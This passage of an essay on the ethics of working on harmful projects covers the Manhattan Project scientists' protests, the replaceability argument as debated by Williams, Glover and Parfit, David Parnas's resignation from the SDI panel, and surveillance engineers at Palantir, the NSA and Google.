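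Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, and he left it with one of Stimson's assistants, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note criticizing the committee for ignoring the lives that the bomb would probably save. But as Byers points out, the committee had weighed saving American lives and concluded that the loss of international trust might outweigh it.

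The Chicago scientists waited for an answer but never received one. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that they "were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". But Burr records that on 26 June George Harrison, Stimson's assistant on atomic matters, sent Stimson a summary of their arguments. By then the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its advice to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity.

Many of the scientists, including some who opposed the Franck Report, also wanted the government to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. The committee adopted that recommendation. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon but did not say it was atomic.

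Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the committee, also changed his mind. On 27 June he argued for giving Japan a preliminary warning so that the United States could keep its position as a humanitarian nation. The government gave no specific warning about the bomb, so a seat on the committee did not guarantee influence either.

### The poll

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who had become director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, explained that he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff one at a time. Each voter put the number of his or her preferred option in an envelope. The 150 votes divided like this:

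| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| Military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives watching, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

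The online copy of Daniels's memo dates the vote to Thursday, 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday. Thursday, 12 July is much more likely. It also fits the account by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, which places the poll before the first test on 16 July.

People have used these figures to support opposite conclusions. JF Ptak Science Books adds the first three options together and gets 87 percent in favor of some military use. Mitchell (2025), in *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*, counts over 80 percent for a demonstration only, apparently by adding the second, third and fourth options. That count is misleading, because most of those voters accepted full use if Japan still refused to surrender, and only 16 chose a demonstration and nothing more.

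When the 69 people in the largest group chose "a military demonstration in Japan", they could have meant a bomb on an isolated naval base or a bomb on a city. Compton had used the phrase "military demonstration" in his June note to mean an actual attack. When Washington asked for his own opinion on 23 July, he replied, "My vote is with the majority", and said that the bomb should be used, but no more drastically than needed to bring surrender. One could even describe the bombing of Hiroshima, followed by three days without another atomic attack, as the majority's choice, though probably few of the 69 would have agreed.

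Only 15 percent of those polled chose the option closest to what the government did. The poll did not ask whether the United States should first publish its surrender terms, the condition Szilard cared most about.

### The petition

Szilard's first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb in the present phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures, and he then softened it to win more support. In the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 others in Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. In that case, they asked him to decide in light of the moral responsibilities involved. They also warned that the first nation to use the bomb might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

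Most signers were not famous, and many held junior posts. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a doctor, signed.

In his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, a scientist who signed at Oak Ridge, writes that Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing. Szilard wanted scientists on record. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though a German who protested risked life and liberty. He wrote that scientists in America risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

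Szilard was right about the comparison, but there was more to fear than displeasure. On the day he wrote the letter, Groves asked Szilard's former laboratory head at Oxford to help collect evidence against Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*). Two undated lists in the same file as the petition sort its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents online, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, though the lists alone do not prove it.

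At Oak Ridge the petition attracted many signers before the army stopped it, on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. In Chicago Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it through Colonel Kenneth Nichols to Groves, who held it until August. One of Stimson's assistants then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The petition failed to reach the president because it had to pass through men who wanted to use the bomb. Truman might well have rejected it anyway, since accepting it would have meant overruling his closest advisers. Most of the scientists could legally object only through official channels, and anyone who described the project to a newspaper could have gone to prison.

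They also spoke late. In a report to Stimson dated 23 April, Groves wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". The Interim Committee made its recommendation ten days before Franck's committee finished its report. At Los Alamos, where scientists were still working on the bomb and their labor mattered more, Robert Wilson held a meeting at which the participants agreed to carry on. The second premise was therefore true of Szilard from early on, true of many others in Chicago only after the government had made its plans, and mostly false at Los Alamos.

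Leaving would have achieved no more than protesting in the summer of 1945. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the army made him hide his reason. For a Chicago scientist with little left to do on the bomb, staying and protesting was probably the better choice, because it did little harm and had a small chance of doing good. That defense is weaker for someone who was still helping to build the bomb and said nothing.

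### After Hiroshima

After the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the project's existence, many scientists began to speak in public. By early September, a group of 17 who were still doing atomic research had told a newspaper they were horrified by the use of their discovery. Their spokesman, Samuel Allison, who had helped direct the first test, said he had hoped a demonstration on an empty island or in Japanese waters would be enough, according to *Scientists Horrified* (Papers Past). In October, Rabinowitch and John Simpson, one of the petition's signers, argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public. Members of the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later that year. It published a censored version of the Franck Report on 1 May 1946 (Kutchesfahani, 2020, *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*).

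Manhattan Project scientists had their clearest success over who would control atomic energy inside the United States. In autumn 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run a new atomic energy commission. Oppenheimer supported it. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, lobbied members of Congress and talked to reporters, and the bill stalled. The law that Truman signed in August 1946 put five civilians in charge of the commission.

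This was less than they had wanted. The law kept atomic research strictly secret. International control had been the main aim of Franck's committee, but the United Nations talks on it failed. The civilian commission paid for the bombs that Ted Taylor designed.

The scientists had more effect in a year of public campaigning than they had through official channels during the war. Congress listened to them partly because they had built the bomb, which could be an argument for having stayed, but they did not need to stay to the end to be heard. Rotblat left the project in 1944, campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

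## "If I do not do it, someone else will"

People offered work on a harmful project often expect it to go on without them, as the atomic bomb project did after Joseph Rotblat left, and decide that they may as well accept. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that taking part makes no difference because someone else would do the same work. Computer science students made this argument in a survey by Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has made it about his own career.

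The philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known example in 1973, and the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reprints it for students. In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find a job, and his wife has to work, which is putting a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but replies that the work will continue without George, and that the post will go to a rival who has no scruples and will push the research harder.

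A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm that result, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams did not dispute this calculation, but he objected that it treats George's opposition to chemical warfare as one more item to add up, when it is one of the commitments around which George has built his life. Lecture notes from Pomona College (2019) give the example of a parent who is committed to looking after their own son rather than children in general, even though other children may be needier. On the utilitarian view, George has to drop his commitment whenever someone else's plans change the calculation, as his rival's zeal does here. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant living by one's own convictions. He also thought that people have a special responsibility for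 what they do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to stop others doing.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover answered Williams in a 1975 paper, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He thought that people who put their own moral purity first often leave others to suffer the consequences. He also denied that George would lose his integrity by overruling his feelings. Someone revolted by animal experiments may think about what medicine gains from them and decide the revulsion was excessive, without becoming a different person.

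Glover had more sympathy for people who can't bring themselves to do a thing than for those who refuse on principle. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. Glover said that a visitor who could not bring himself to do it would be showing an admirable trait that had too strong a hold on him. He thought a visitor would be self-indulgent if he let the nineteen die and explained that he had read Williams and must protect his integrity.

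Integrity surely has some value, but not so much that George should keep it however many people would die as a result. How much he should give up for it depends partly on how much his refusal would change, which is a question of fact.

### Four premises

The argument that the older chemist put to George is unusual, because he said the replacement would be worse. Most people say only that the replacement would be just as bad:

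1. If I refuse, someone else will take the post.
2. That person will do the work about as well as I would.
3. My refusal will have no other effects that matter.
4. Doing something is not wrong if the result would have been the same without me.

Glover noticed that this argument would also permit working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber at a concentration camp, since somebody else can always be found to do those jobs. Hardly anyone accepts that. But Glover, who thought consequences mattered most, also saw that the argument is hard to refute for people who share his view. They can't just point to the horrible examples, and have to find out which premise is false in a given case.

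### How much a refusal changes

The claims about the replacement can be put into numbers. Suppose that a worker produces 1 unit of harmful work a year. If she refuses the post, it stays empty with probability *e*. Otherwise someone else takes it and produces *r*. The expected output without her is *r*(1 − *e*), so the expected difference made by refusing is

1 − *r*(1 − *e*).

If a perfect substitute is certain to step in, *e* is 0, *r* is 1, and refusing changes nothing. People describe this situation when they say that someone else will do it. If George's rival is certain to take the job and would produce 20 percent more than George, the difference is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so George's refusal adds to the harm.

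For an ordinary post that employers can fill fairly easily, with *e* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.95, the difference is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 0.145, so refusing removes about a seventh of one worker's output. For a rare specialist, with *e* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.6, it is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64, more than four times as much. *e* can also represent a delay. A post that stays empty for five weeks loses about a tenth of a year's work, and one that stays empty for almost five months loses about 40 percent.

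These figures leave out what the replacement would otherwise have been doing. If he leaves an equally harmful job that nobody fills, the harm he does in the new post equals the harm he stops doing in the old one, so the refusal removes one whole worker from harmful work. If he leaves a useful job, society loses that work. The table assumes that a unit of useful work does as much good as a unit of harmful work does harm, and that the replacement is as productive in the new job as he was in the old one.

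| What the replacement would otherwise do, and what follows | Ordinary post | Rare specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters either way | 0.145 | 0.64 |
| Equally harmful work, and his old post stays empty | 1 | 1 |
| Equally harmful work, and an outsider may fill his old post, at the same odds | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Useful work, while the person who refused does 1 unit of useful work | 0.29 | 1.28 |
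| Useful work, while the person who refused does nothing useful | −0.71 | 0.28 |

The numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on facts that people rarely look up. An ordinary worker who turns down a harmful job and then does no other work may do more harm than good, because her replacement leaves useful work to take the job. If she finds useful work instead, she does more good than harm, though the benefit is smaller if someone else would have done that work just as well.

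The argument is weakest for the people most in demand, since employers pursue them because substitutes are scarce or worse. A specialist who negotiates her salary on the grounds that nobody else could do the job can hardly also claim that someone else would do it. The argument's strength depends on the gap between the person hired and the next candidate, not on skill alone, so a highly skilled chemist with fifty equally skilled competitors is easy to replace. The army kept replacing the construction workers who left Hanford, but it would have had more trouble replacing the leading physicists at Los Alamos.

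A person who relies on this argument should therefore ask how many others applied. If she learns that the post has been vacant for a year and takes it anyway, solely because someone else would, she is rationalizing. She should also ask who told her that she was replaceable, because that person may be trying to recruit her, as in George's case.

### What else a refusal does

Refusing a job can have other effects even when a substitute is certain to do it equally well, and Glover thought these effects were the best answer to the weapons scientist's argument. The other applicants probably don't choose their work for its social value, so little of value may be lost if one of them leaves his old job for the weapons job, whereas a scientist who refuses on moral grounds can look for something more useful to do. Her refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who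 know her, and it leaves her free to campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite.

Refusals can also build on each other. Glover called this a spiral, and gave the example of a small political party that gains votes because people see others voting for it. If a few refusals make the next one easier, the earliest may matter far more than they seem to. Nobody can say in advance how many refusals it would take to start a spiral, and most never start one.

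Glover also considered the scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly. The older chemist had roughly this in mind for George, whose lack of enthusiasm would make him less harmful than his rival. Such a scientist would have to deceive his employer for years, and Glover doubted that anyone could confine that much dishonesty to one part of his life. He might also come to despise himself in a way that no clever argument would cure, and people who have lost their self-respect find it hard to behave well. If George worked normally instead, he would differ less from his rival, and the case for taking the job would be weaker.

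Glover admitted that these effects do not always favor refusing. He described an obscure scientist with a large family to support, little money and hardly any chance of another job. No one would notice his refusal, and he would have no useful work to move to. George is in almost exactly this situation, so for Glover the case against George taking the job is quite weak.

### Beans and bullets

People often confuse replaceability with a different excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Glover tested this second excuse with a story about a village where a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return, feeling guilty. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so every bandit takes one bean from each plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave with clear consciences, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

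Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager, not zero. He called this the principle of divisibility. Suppose a thousand people contribute equally to a weapon that kills 10,000, and the number of deaths rises in proportion to the work done. Each person has then contributed a share equal to ten deaths, even though nobody could trace a particular death to a particular engineer.

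The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election that one candidate will win by thousands of votes. It also doesn't refute the excuse of someone who really is replaceable. The bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans on the plates, but if the weapons engineer stays at home and a perfect substitute takes her place, all the deaths still happen.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a closer case. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If we look only at the effects of each act separately, neither person has harmed him, because he would have died anyway. Yet together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act which harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He therefore rejected the premise that an act is permissible whenever the result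 would have been the same without it, while still treating consequences as morally important.

It is less clear that this covers the weapons engineer, because both gunmen fired, while her rival has only applied for a job. Parfit proposed that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If other applicants are willing to take the job, that group has to include people who never worked on the weapon, because the laboratory would have hired them unless they refused too. It seems odd to say that an unsuccessful applicant helped to cause the deaths. But for a profession, Parfit's question about what a group could have prevented is better than asking what each member alone could change.

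### Parnas resigns

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the government began research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Critics called it Star Wars. In May 1985 the Pentagon invited David Parnas, a leading software engineer, to join a panel on the computing it would need. Parnas was not a pacifist and had advised the US military for more than a decade. The panel's ten members each received $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Parnas wrote in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (Parnas, 1987) that he had been told SDI was a way out of the arms race, but he resigned after two months.

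Parnas objected mainly on technical grounds. The software would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to fool it. Nobody could know what an attack would look like, so nobody could write a reliable specification or run a realistic test, and there would be no time to fix errors once missiles were in the air. Parnas pointed out that NASA could postpone a space shuttle launch, but the president could not call the Soviet Union to postpone a nuclear war. He admitted that he was not modest, but wrote that if he had the job of building the system and unlimited resources, he "could not do it".

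Some colleagues agreed with him but still wanted the program to continue. In an essay that December, Parnas reported that several people had told him they knew the software could not be built, but thought the project might pay for some good research. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), a *Peace Magazine* interview, he recalled others saying "but it is good for my laboratory". Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. He was struck that otherwise thoughtful people said such things without embarrassment.

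Parnas replied that the American public was paying for the program because it had been offered the hope of a defense. He asked whether it was honest to take the money while believing that hope to be false, but left the question open, saying he was no expert on morality. He was more definite that money was being wasted. In his experience, the Pentagon officials who chose research projects could rarely judge them, and he had seen expensive studies shelved immediately. He said that the SDI organization was too busy promoting the program to judge its research, and that everyone on his panel stood to profit if the program continued. He argued that any good research would have uses well beyond SDI, and that independent scientists and engineers should manage it.

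His colleagues could have added, probably correctly, that if they turned the money down, another laboratory would take it. But a scientist who privately thought the system impossible could offer her opinion as well as her research. Congress was paying for SDI partly because experts seemed to think it might work. A respected expert willing to explain in public why the system would fail was much harder to replace than a laboratory that took the money and kept quiet.

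The panel carried on after Parnas resigned, and many other computer scientists could have filled his seat. His resignation still attracted wide press coverage in the United States, Canada and Europe, and helped prompt a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised that he didn't. Richard Ruquist, an engineer who had once been enthusiastic about missile defense, gave up more when he left his job at a major SDI contractor in February 1987. He did so to speak freely, as he explained in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (Ruquist, 1988).

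### The program's defenders

At the MIT debate, Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and Charles Seitz, another member who had stayed on it, argued that the software was feasible. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), written for use in computing courses, describes their case. Seitz thought that Parnas had concentrated on programming methods when the structure of the whole system mattered more, and that a hierarchy of separate modules, each with its own task, would be easier to build and test. Bowyer judges that this did not answer Parnas's objection that nobody could test the complete system under realistic conditions, however well its parts were built.

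Even if Seitz was wrong about that, he did not need the replaceability argument, because someone who thinks a project will work and will protect people has a direct reason to join it. Replaceability is an argument for people who already suspect that the work should not be done.

Other defenders later said that it did not matter whether SDI could work, because trying to respond to it had helped bring about the Soviet Union's collapse. This may be partly true, and if so, Parnas's candor could have weakened a useful bluff. But such a bluff also deceives the taxpayers who pay for it, and the colleagues who wrote to Parnas had talked about their laboratories without mentioning defeating the Soviet Union.

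Despite refusals and resignations, the United States had spent about $100 billion on missile defense by 2001, according to an estimate that Bowyer cites from *Science*.

### When everyone can say it

If a government wants to fill ten posts in a chemical weapons laboratory, and a hundred equally good chemists would each accept one, any of them can truthfully say that her refusal would change nothing. Ninety-one would have to refuse before a post stayed empty. The argument therefore holds for each chemist separately, but if they all act on it, the government fills its laboratory. If all hundred refused, the argument would no longer hold for any of them, because anyone who accepted would fill a post that would otherwise stay empty.

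This argument can't settle what the profession should do, because each chemist takes the others' behavior as given, and that behavior is what the profession has to decide. The only other people the profession as a whole could point to are chemists in other countries. The argument then depends on whether a foreign government would build the weapon. That is the race argument, which has to be justified separately.

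The usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", does not work well against an individual. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, noted that a chemist can describe her act more exactly, as accepting a weapons job that someone equally qualified would otherwise take. If every chemist did that, the result would be the same as before. The retort is more useful to people who can act together, because they can change how many willing substitutes there are.

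Scientists tried this with SDI. In 1985 many of them, including Nobel Prize winners, pledged to refuse its money. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) praised them for acting against their own interests, since many could have spent the money on their favorite problems. In the terms used above, each signature raises *e* and lowers *r*, which makes the excuse a little less true for everyone else. If enough of the best candidates sign that the ordinary post stays empty half the time and the average replacement is only 80 percent as productive, one more refusal makes a difference of 0.6 instead of 0.145.

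Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, worried about SDI's goals but opposed this kind of campaign. In February 1987, he argued in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (Ruina) that scientists should be very cautious about pressing colleagues over whose money to take, because universities depend on people judging each other's work on its merits. The biologist Philip Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* (Siekevitz) that politics had already shaped the funding, so pressure was also coming from the other side.

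Ruina had identified a real problem, since a pledge that works through fear of one's colleagues may silence people like Seitz, who sincerely thought the system could be built. Still, a voluntary pledge leaves them free to say so and to take the money. It mainly affects scientists who share the signers' doubts but had assumed that a colleague would accept the grant if they did not. Once that colleague has signed, these scientists have to decide whether they think the work is right.

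## Building one part of a system: surveillance engineers

The scientists who pledged to refuse missile defense money knew what they were refusing, but surveillance engineers can find it harder to say what they are helping to build. One engineer writes code that matches names across databases, another speeds up searches, and an analyst neither has met uses the result to find someone. Millions of people each lose a little privacy. Worse harms, such as the arrest of a government critic, depend on how a customer decides to use the software, and the same software may have helped catch a murderer.

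An engineer in this position can offer several reasons for thinking that the harm is someone else's responsibility:

- I only write one component.
- The tool is neutral, and its users are responsible for what they do with it.
- It affects only bad people.
- The law permits it.

### "I only write one component"

Since the 1970s programmers have divided large programs into modules that hide their inner workings, so that other programmers can use them without knowing how they work. Computer scientists call this information hiding, an idea that goes back to a 1972 paper by David Parnas, who later resigned from the missile defense panel. It makes large programs manageable, but engineers also learn from it to treat everything outside their own module as somebody else's responsibility.

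Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers on four continents about guidelines that ask them to consider how their systems might do harm. The engineers readily agreed that harm was possible, but thought it was someone else's job to deal with it, almost always at another stage of production. One, who had built a translation demo from ready-made parts, said his team was not fully responsible for the framework because others had written it, that the next engineer would know about bias, and that the client had final responsibility. The technical lead of a virtual reality company with defense customers worked much closer to the users, but he was glad that program managers dealt with the users because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

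If everyone in the chain reasons like this, nobody does the checking. These engineers' reasoning looks more like ethical fading than rationalization, because few of them seem to have been trying to ease a guilty conscience. The translation engineer apologized at the start of his interview because he thought his project was too simple to be useful for research on ethics.

Some of them saw things differently outside work. When one engineer told friends he worked in AI, they asked whether he was getting people killed with drones. "You can't say it's not true because it is true," he told the interviewers. Another did not know whether the US Army was using the team's software, and wanted employers to tell engineers where their work ends up.

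One engineer's team automated quality control for manufacturers. A client asked the team to track the movements of garment workers and called the project "object tracking". The engineer watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realized that the system would report a worker taking a break as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

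Widder and Nafus suspect that she may have been the only person to inspect the videos. Her component was no larger than anyone else's, but she knew what it was for, and her team's delay was enough to end the project. It is unclear from the interviews how common such cases are, because the researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts. Later work still relies on their main finding. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how people take responsibility only for the parts they directly control.

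Engineers who say "I only write one component" are usually telling the truth, and working on one component does reduce their control over the result. But it is a poor reason not to find out what the whole system does when they could learn this by asking a question or watching a video.

### "The tool is neutral"

Another engineer Widder and Nafus interviewed compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. He said that if a customer used the equipment to make gun barrels, he did not know how he could prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

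He had a point, because pipe has thousands of uses and a maker of machinery cannot follow them all. The argument gets weaker as the range of uses narrows. In *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), a machine learning researcher describes working on facial identification, which puts a name to a face. He could not think of an ethically unproblematic use, and he expected customers such as airports and the police. Without having to win an argument about ethics, he persuaded his managers to switch to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He told them that the team was too small for the harder task.

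Suppliers can also choose their customers, even when they sell something as general as computer storage. In August 2025 journalists reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees protested, and the company fired several of them. In September Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its services.

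Developers may also overlook the harm that surveillance does because they think of harm mainly as physical injury, which surveillance software seldom causes by itself. In a small interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers thought of harm this way and, even when they wanted to prevent it, ultimately left the responsibility to users. Only a developer of healthcare software felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

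### Palantir

Palantir sells software that lets analysts search data combined from many sources. In spring 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants, agreed to pay the company $30 million for "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements. Thirteen former employees then condemned Palantir's work with the Trump administration, according to NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025). They included software engineers, managers and a member of the privacy and civil liberties team. They said that when they joined, they believed in a code of conduct under which the software should protect the vulnerable.

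Another former employee gave a fuller account in WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They're the Bad Guys* (April 2026). Employees had told themselves that the push for security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might infringe on civil liberties, and that Palantir would prevent the abuses. The former employee said, "Now we're not preventing them. We seem to be enabling them."

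This was the inside-influence argument applied to a whole company: if the work will go ahead anyway, it is better for people who care about privacy to do it. That can be a good reason, but only if the company is willing to turn customers down, and the ICE contract gave the former employees grounds to doubt that it was. They could also no longer call the tool neutral, because the contract specified its purpose.

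Palantir had worked with ICE since 2014, according to The A.V. Club's *Palantir employees are starting to ask*, so anyone who joined after that could have known that ICE was a customer. The former employees might reply that the government had changed how it treated migrants. But engineers who build a lasting system for an agency are also building it for future governments, which can always make such changes.

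Palantir's leaders still defend the work. In April 2026 the company published a short manifesto based on a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp. In it, the company argued that American technology companies must build AI weapons and not give in to protesters, because the country's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" (Fortune, 2026). This race argument supports intelligence work against a foreign rival much better than it supports tracking migrants inside the United States.

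It is hard to tell how many of Palantir's engineers agree with him. The company forbids employees to speak to the press and requires those who leave to sign agreements not to disparage it, according to WIRED. One employee complained about the manifesto that "we taped a 'kick me' sign on our own backs", an objection to the bad publicity and not necessarily to the work.

### "It affects only bad people"

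In September 2014, 43 reservists and former members of Unit 8200 announced that they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians. They wrote that many people think military intelligence work raises no moral dilemmas and only reduces violence, but that their own service had taught them otherwise. They said the unit collected private information, including details of health and sexuality, about people who had nothing to do with violence, and that Israel could use it to pressure those people into becoming informers.

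The army said it had no record of the abuses the 43 reservists described, and criticized them for going to the press before raising the abuses with their commanders. About 200 other reservists from the unit signed a letter condemning the refusal. The two groups disagreed partly about the facts, most of which outsiders cannot check. Not all of the 43 were engineers. Some had listened to calls or analyzed them, so they knew far more about the people under surveillance than someone who maintains the recording system.

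A Chinese software engineer gave a comparable account to the BBC in 2021. He said that he had installed cameras in police stations in Xinjiang that were supposed to read the emotions of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and that the government treated Uyghurs like laboratory rats. He spoke anonymously because he feared for his safety. He told the BBC how he later judged the work, but his account doesn't include his reasons for taking the job. Other engineers of Chinese systems have good reason not to speak publicly, so there is much less evidence for China than for the United States.

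Some computer science students defend surveillance by saying that it will not hurt them. "I don't have anything to hide," one told Abdalla and colleagues in their 2026 survey. Surveillance may not hurt a law-abiding student in Canada or the United States, but it can hurt a journalist whose sources a government wants to find, or a person who becomes a suspect because of a mistaken match.

Another student was happy for companies to spy on foreigners but thought that "spying on Americans is not acceptable". A foreign engineer could say the same with the countries reversed, so the student would have to explain why Americans deserve protection that others do not. A more careful version of this view is that governments owe special duties to their own citizens and have to watch for attacks from abroad. American law makes a similar distinction, and at least one engineer tried to build it into his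 software.

### "The law permits it"

William Binney, a mathematician, worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA) for more than thirty years. In the 1990s he and a few colleagues built ThinThread, which searched phone and internet traffic for connections between people. To stay within the law, they designed it to encrypt Americans' identities until a judge gave permission to reveal them. The agency's leaders chose a much more expensive system instead.

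Binney retired at the end of October 2001. He said the agency had begun to collect Americans' records in bulk after the September attacks, using parts of his software without the privacy protections. Ten years later he said he should apologize to the American people. The details come largely from Binney and his colleagues, because the programs were secret.

Binney had a good reason for the work at the time. He wanted to find threats without spying illegally on Americans, and he designed the software to do that. But once he handed it over, he could not make anyone keep the protections. Engineers who justify their work by a safeguard also need to ask who can remove it.

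Edward Snowden had wanted to serve his country after the September 11 attacks. As a contractor in Japan, he designed a system for backing up the NSA's files, a component that looks harmless by itself. In his 2019 memoir, he wrote that he had helped make it possible for a single government to collect, store and search the world's communications. He reached that conclusion by considering the whole system rather than the backup software alone.

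A secret court had approved the bulk collection of phone records that Snowden exposed in 2013, so the engineers who ran it could truthfully say that judges had allowed it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government relied on did not authorize it. It would be unfair to blame engineers for not foreseeing the ruling, but a secret approval is weaker than an ordinary one because the people affected cannot challenge it.

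The NSA's defenders can say that spying prevents attacks, and for some programs the evidence supports them. In 2014 a federal privacy board found no case in which the bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Later that year it found that a separate program, which targeted foreigners abroad, had been valuable. An engineer on the second program had a much better justification than one on the phone records program, although probably neither had seen the evidence.

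### What refusing changed

In August 2018 The Intercept reported that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google who was not on the project, resigned at the end of that month. He told US senators that a prototype linked people's searches to their phone numbers, which would have helped the authorities see who had searched for what. About 1,400 employees signed a letter saying that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work, because the company had not told them what it was building.

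Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that the search engine could answer more than 99 percent of queries and would give people better information than they had, for example about medical treatment. This is a serious defense, since censored search may be better than the available alternatives, but it does not address Poulson's point about phone numbers. Google told Congress in 2019 that it had ended the project. Politicians and human rights groups had also objected, so it is unclear how much the employees' objections contributed to that decision.

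Google had already decided in 2018 not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video with AI, after more than 3,000 employees signed a petition. Palantir took over the work, according to Fortune. People who argue that someone else will do the work if they refuse can cite this case. But Google also adopted a policy against building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, and kept it until February 2025. The protests did not stop the Pentagon, but they helped keep a very capable company out of some of this work for almost seven years.

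In 2022, Widder and colleagues collected 115 survey responses from software engineers who had ethical concerns about their work, and interviewed 21 of them. Eleven described being asked to contribute to systems for watching workers or citizens. Because the respondents volunteered, the study cannot show how common such concerns are, but it does show what these engineers did about them.

Some tried to fix the problem. One programmer's manager wanted workplace software to show where employees were at all times, though most had installed it on their own phones. The programmer offered to make the software stop tracking employees whenever they left the site. His manager agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but said the change was too much work. The programmer resigned and later heard that the client had canceled the project.

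Others worked slowly. An engineer upgrading a device for telephone networks learned that its main customer was AT&T and suspected its main use was tracking for the NSA. He thought he was powerless because the device was already in service and he was making only minor improvements. One respondent deliberately built a poor tool for getting past spam filters. Another turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken it "and had done a bad job of it". Glover had doubted that a weapons scientist could live with deceiving an employer for years, but these jobs were shorter and the harm was smaller.

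Money and visas limited what people could do. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American work visas who lose their job must find a new one quickly or leave the country. A second interviewee found it easier to act because he had inherited life insurance money from his father.

Refusing worked best for narrow problems. Managers were often willing to fix a bug, but an engineer who objected to the whole product was in effect asking the company to give up its income. One interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, said that objecting would amount to threatening to leave unless the founders shut the company down, and that they would answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

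### What researchers and developers said they would do

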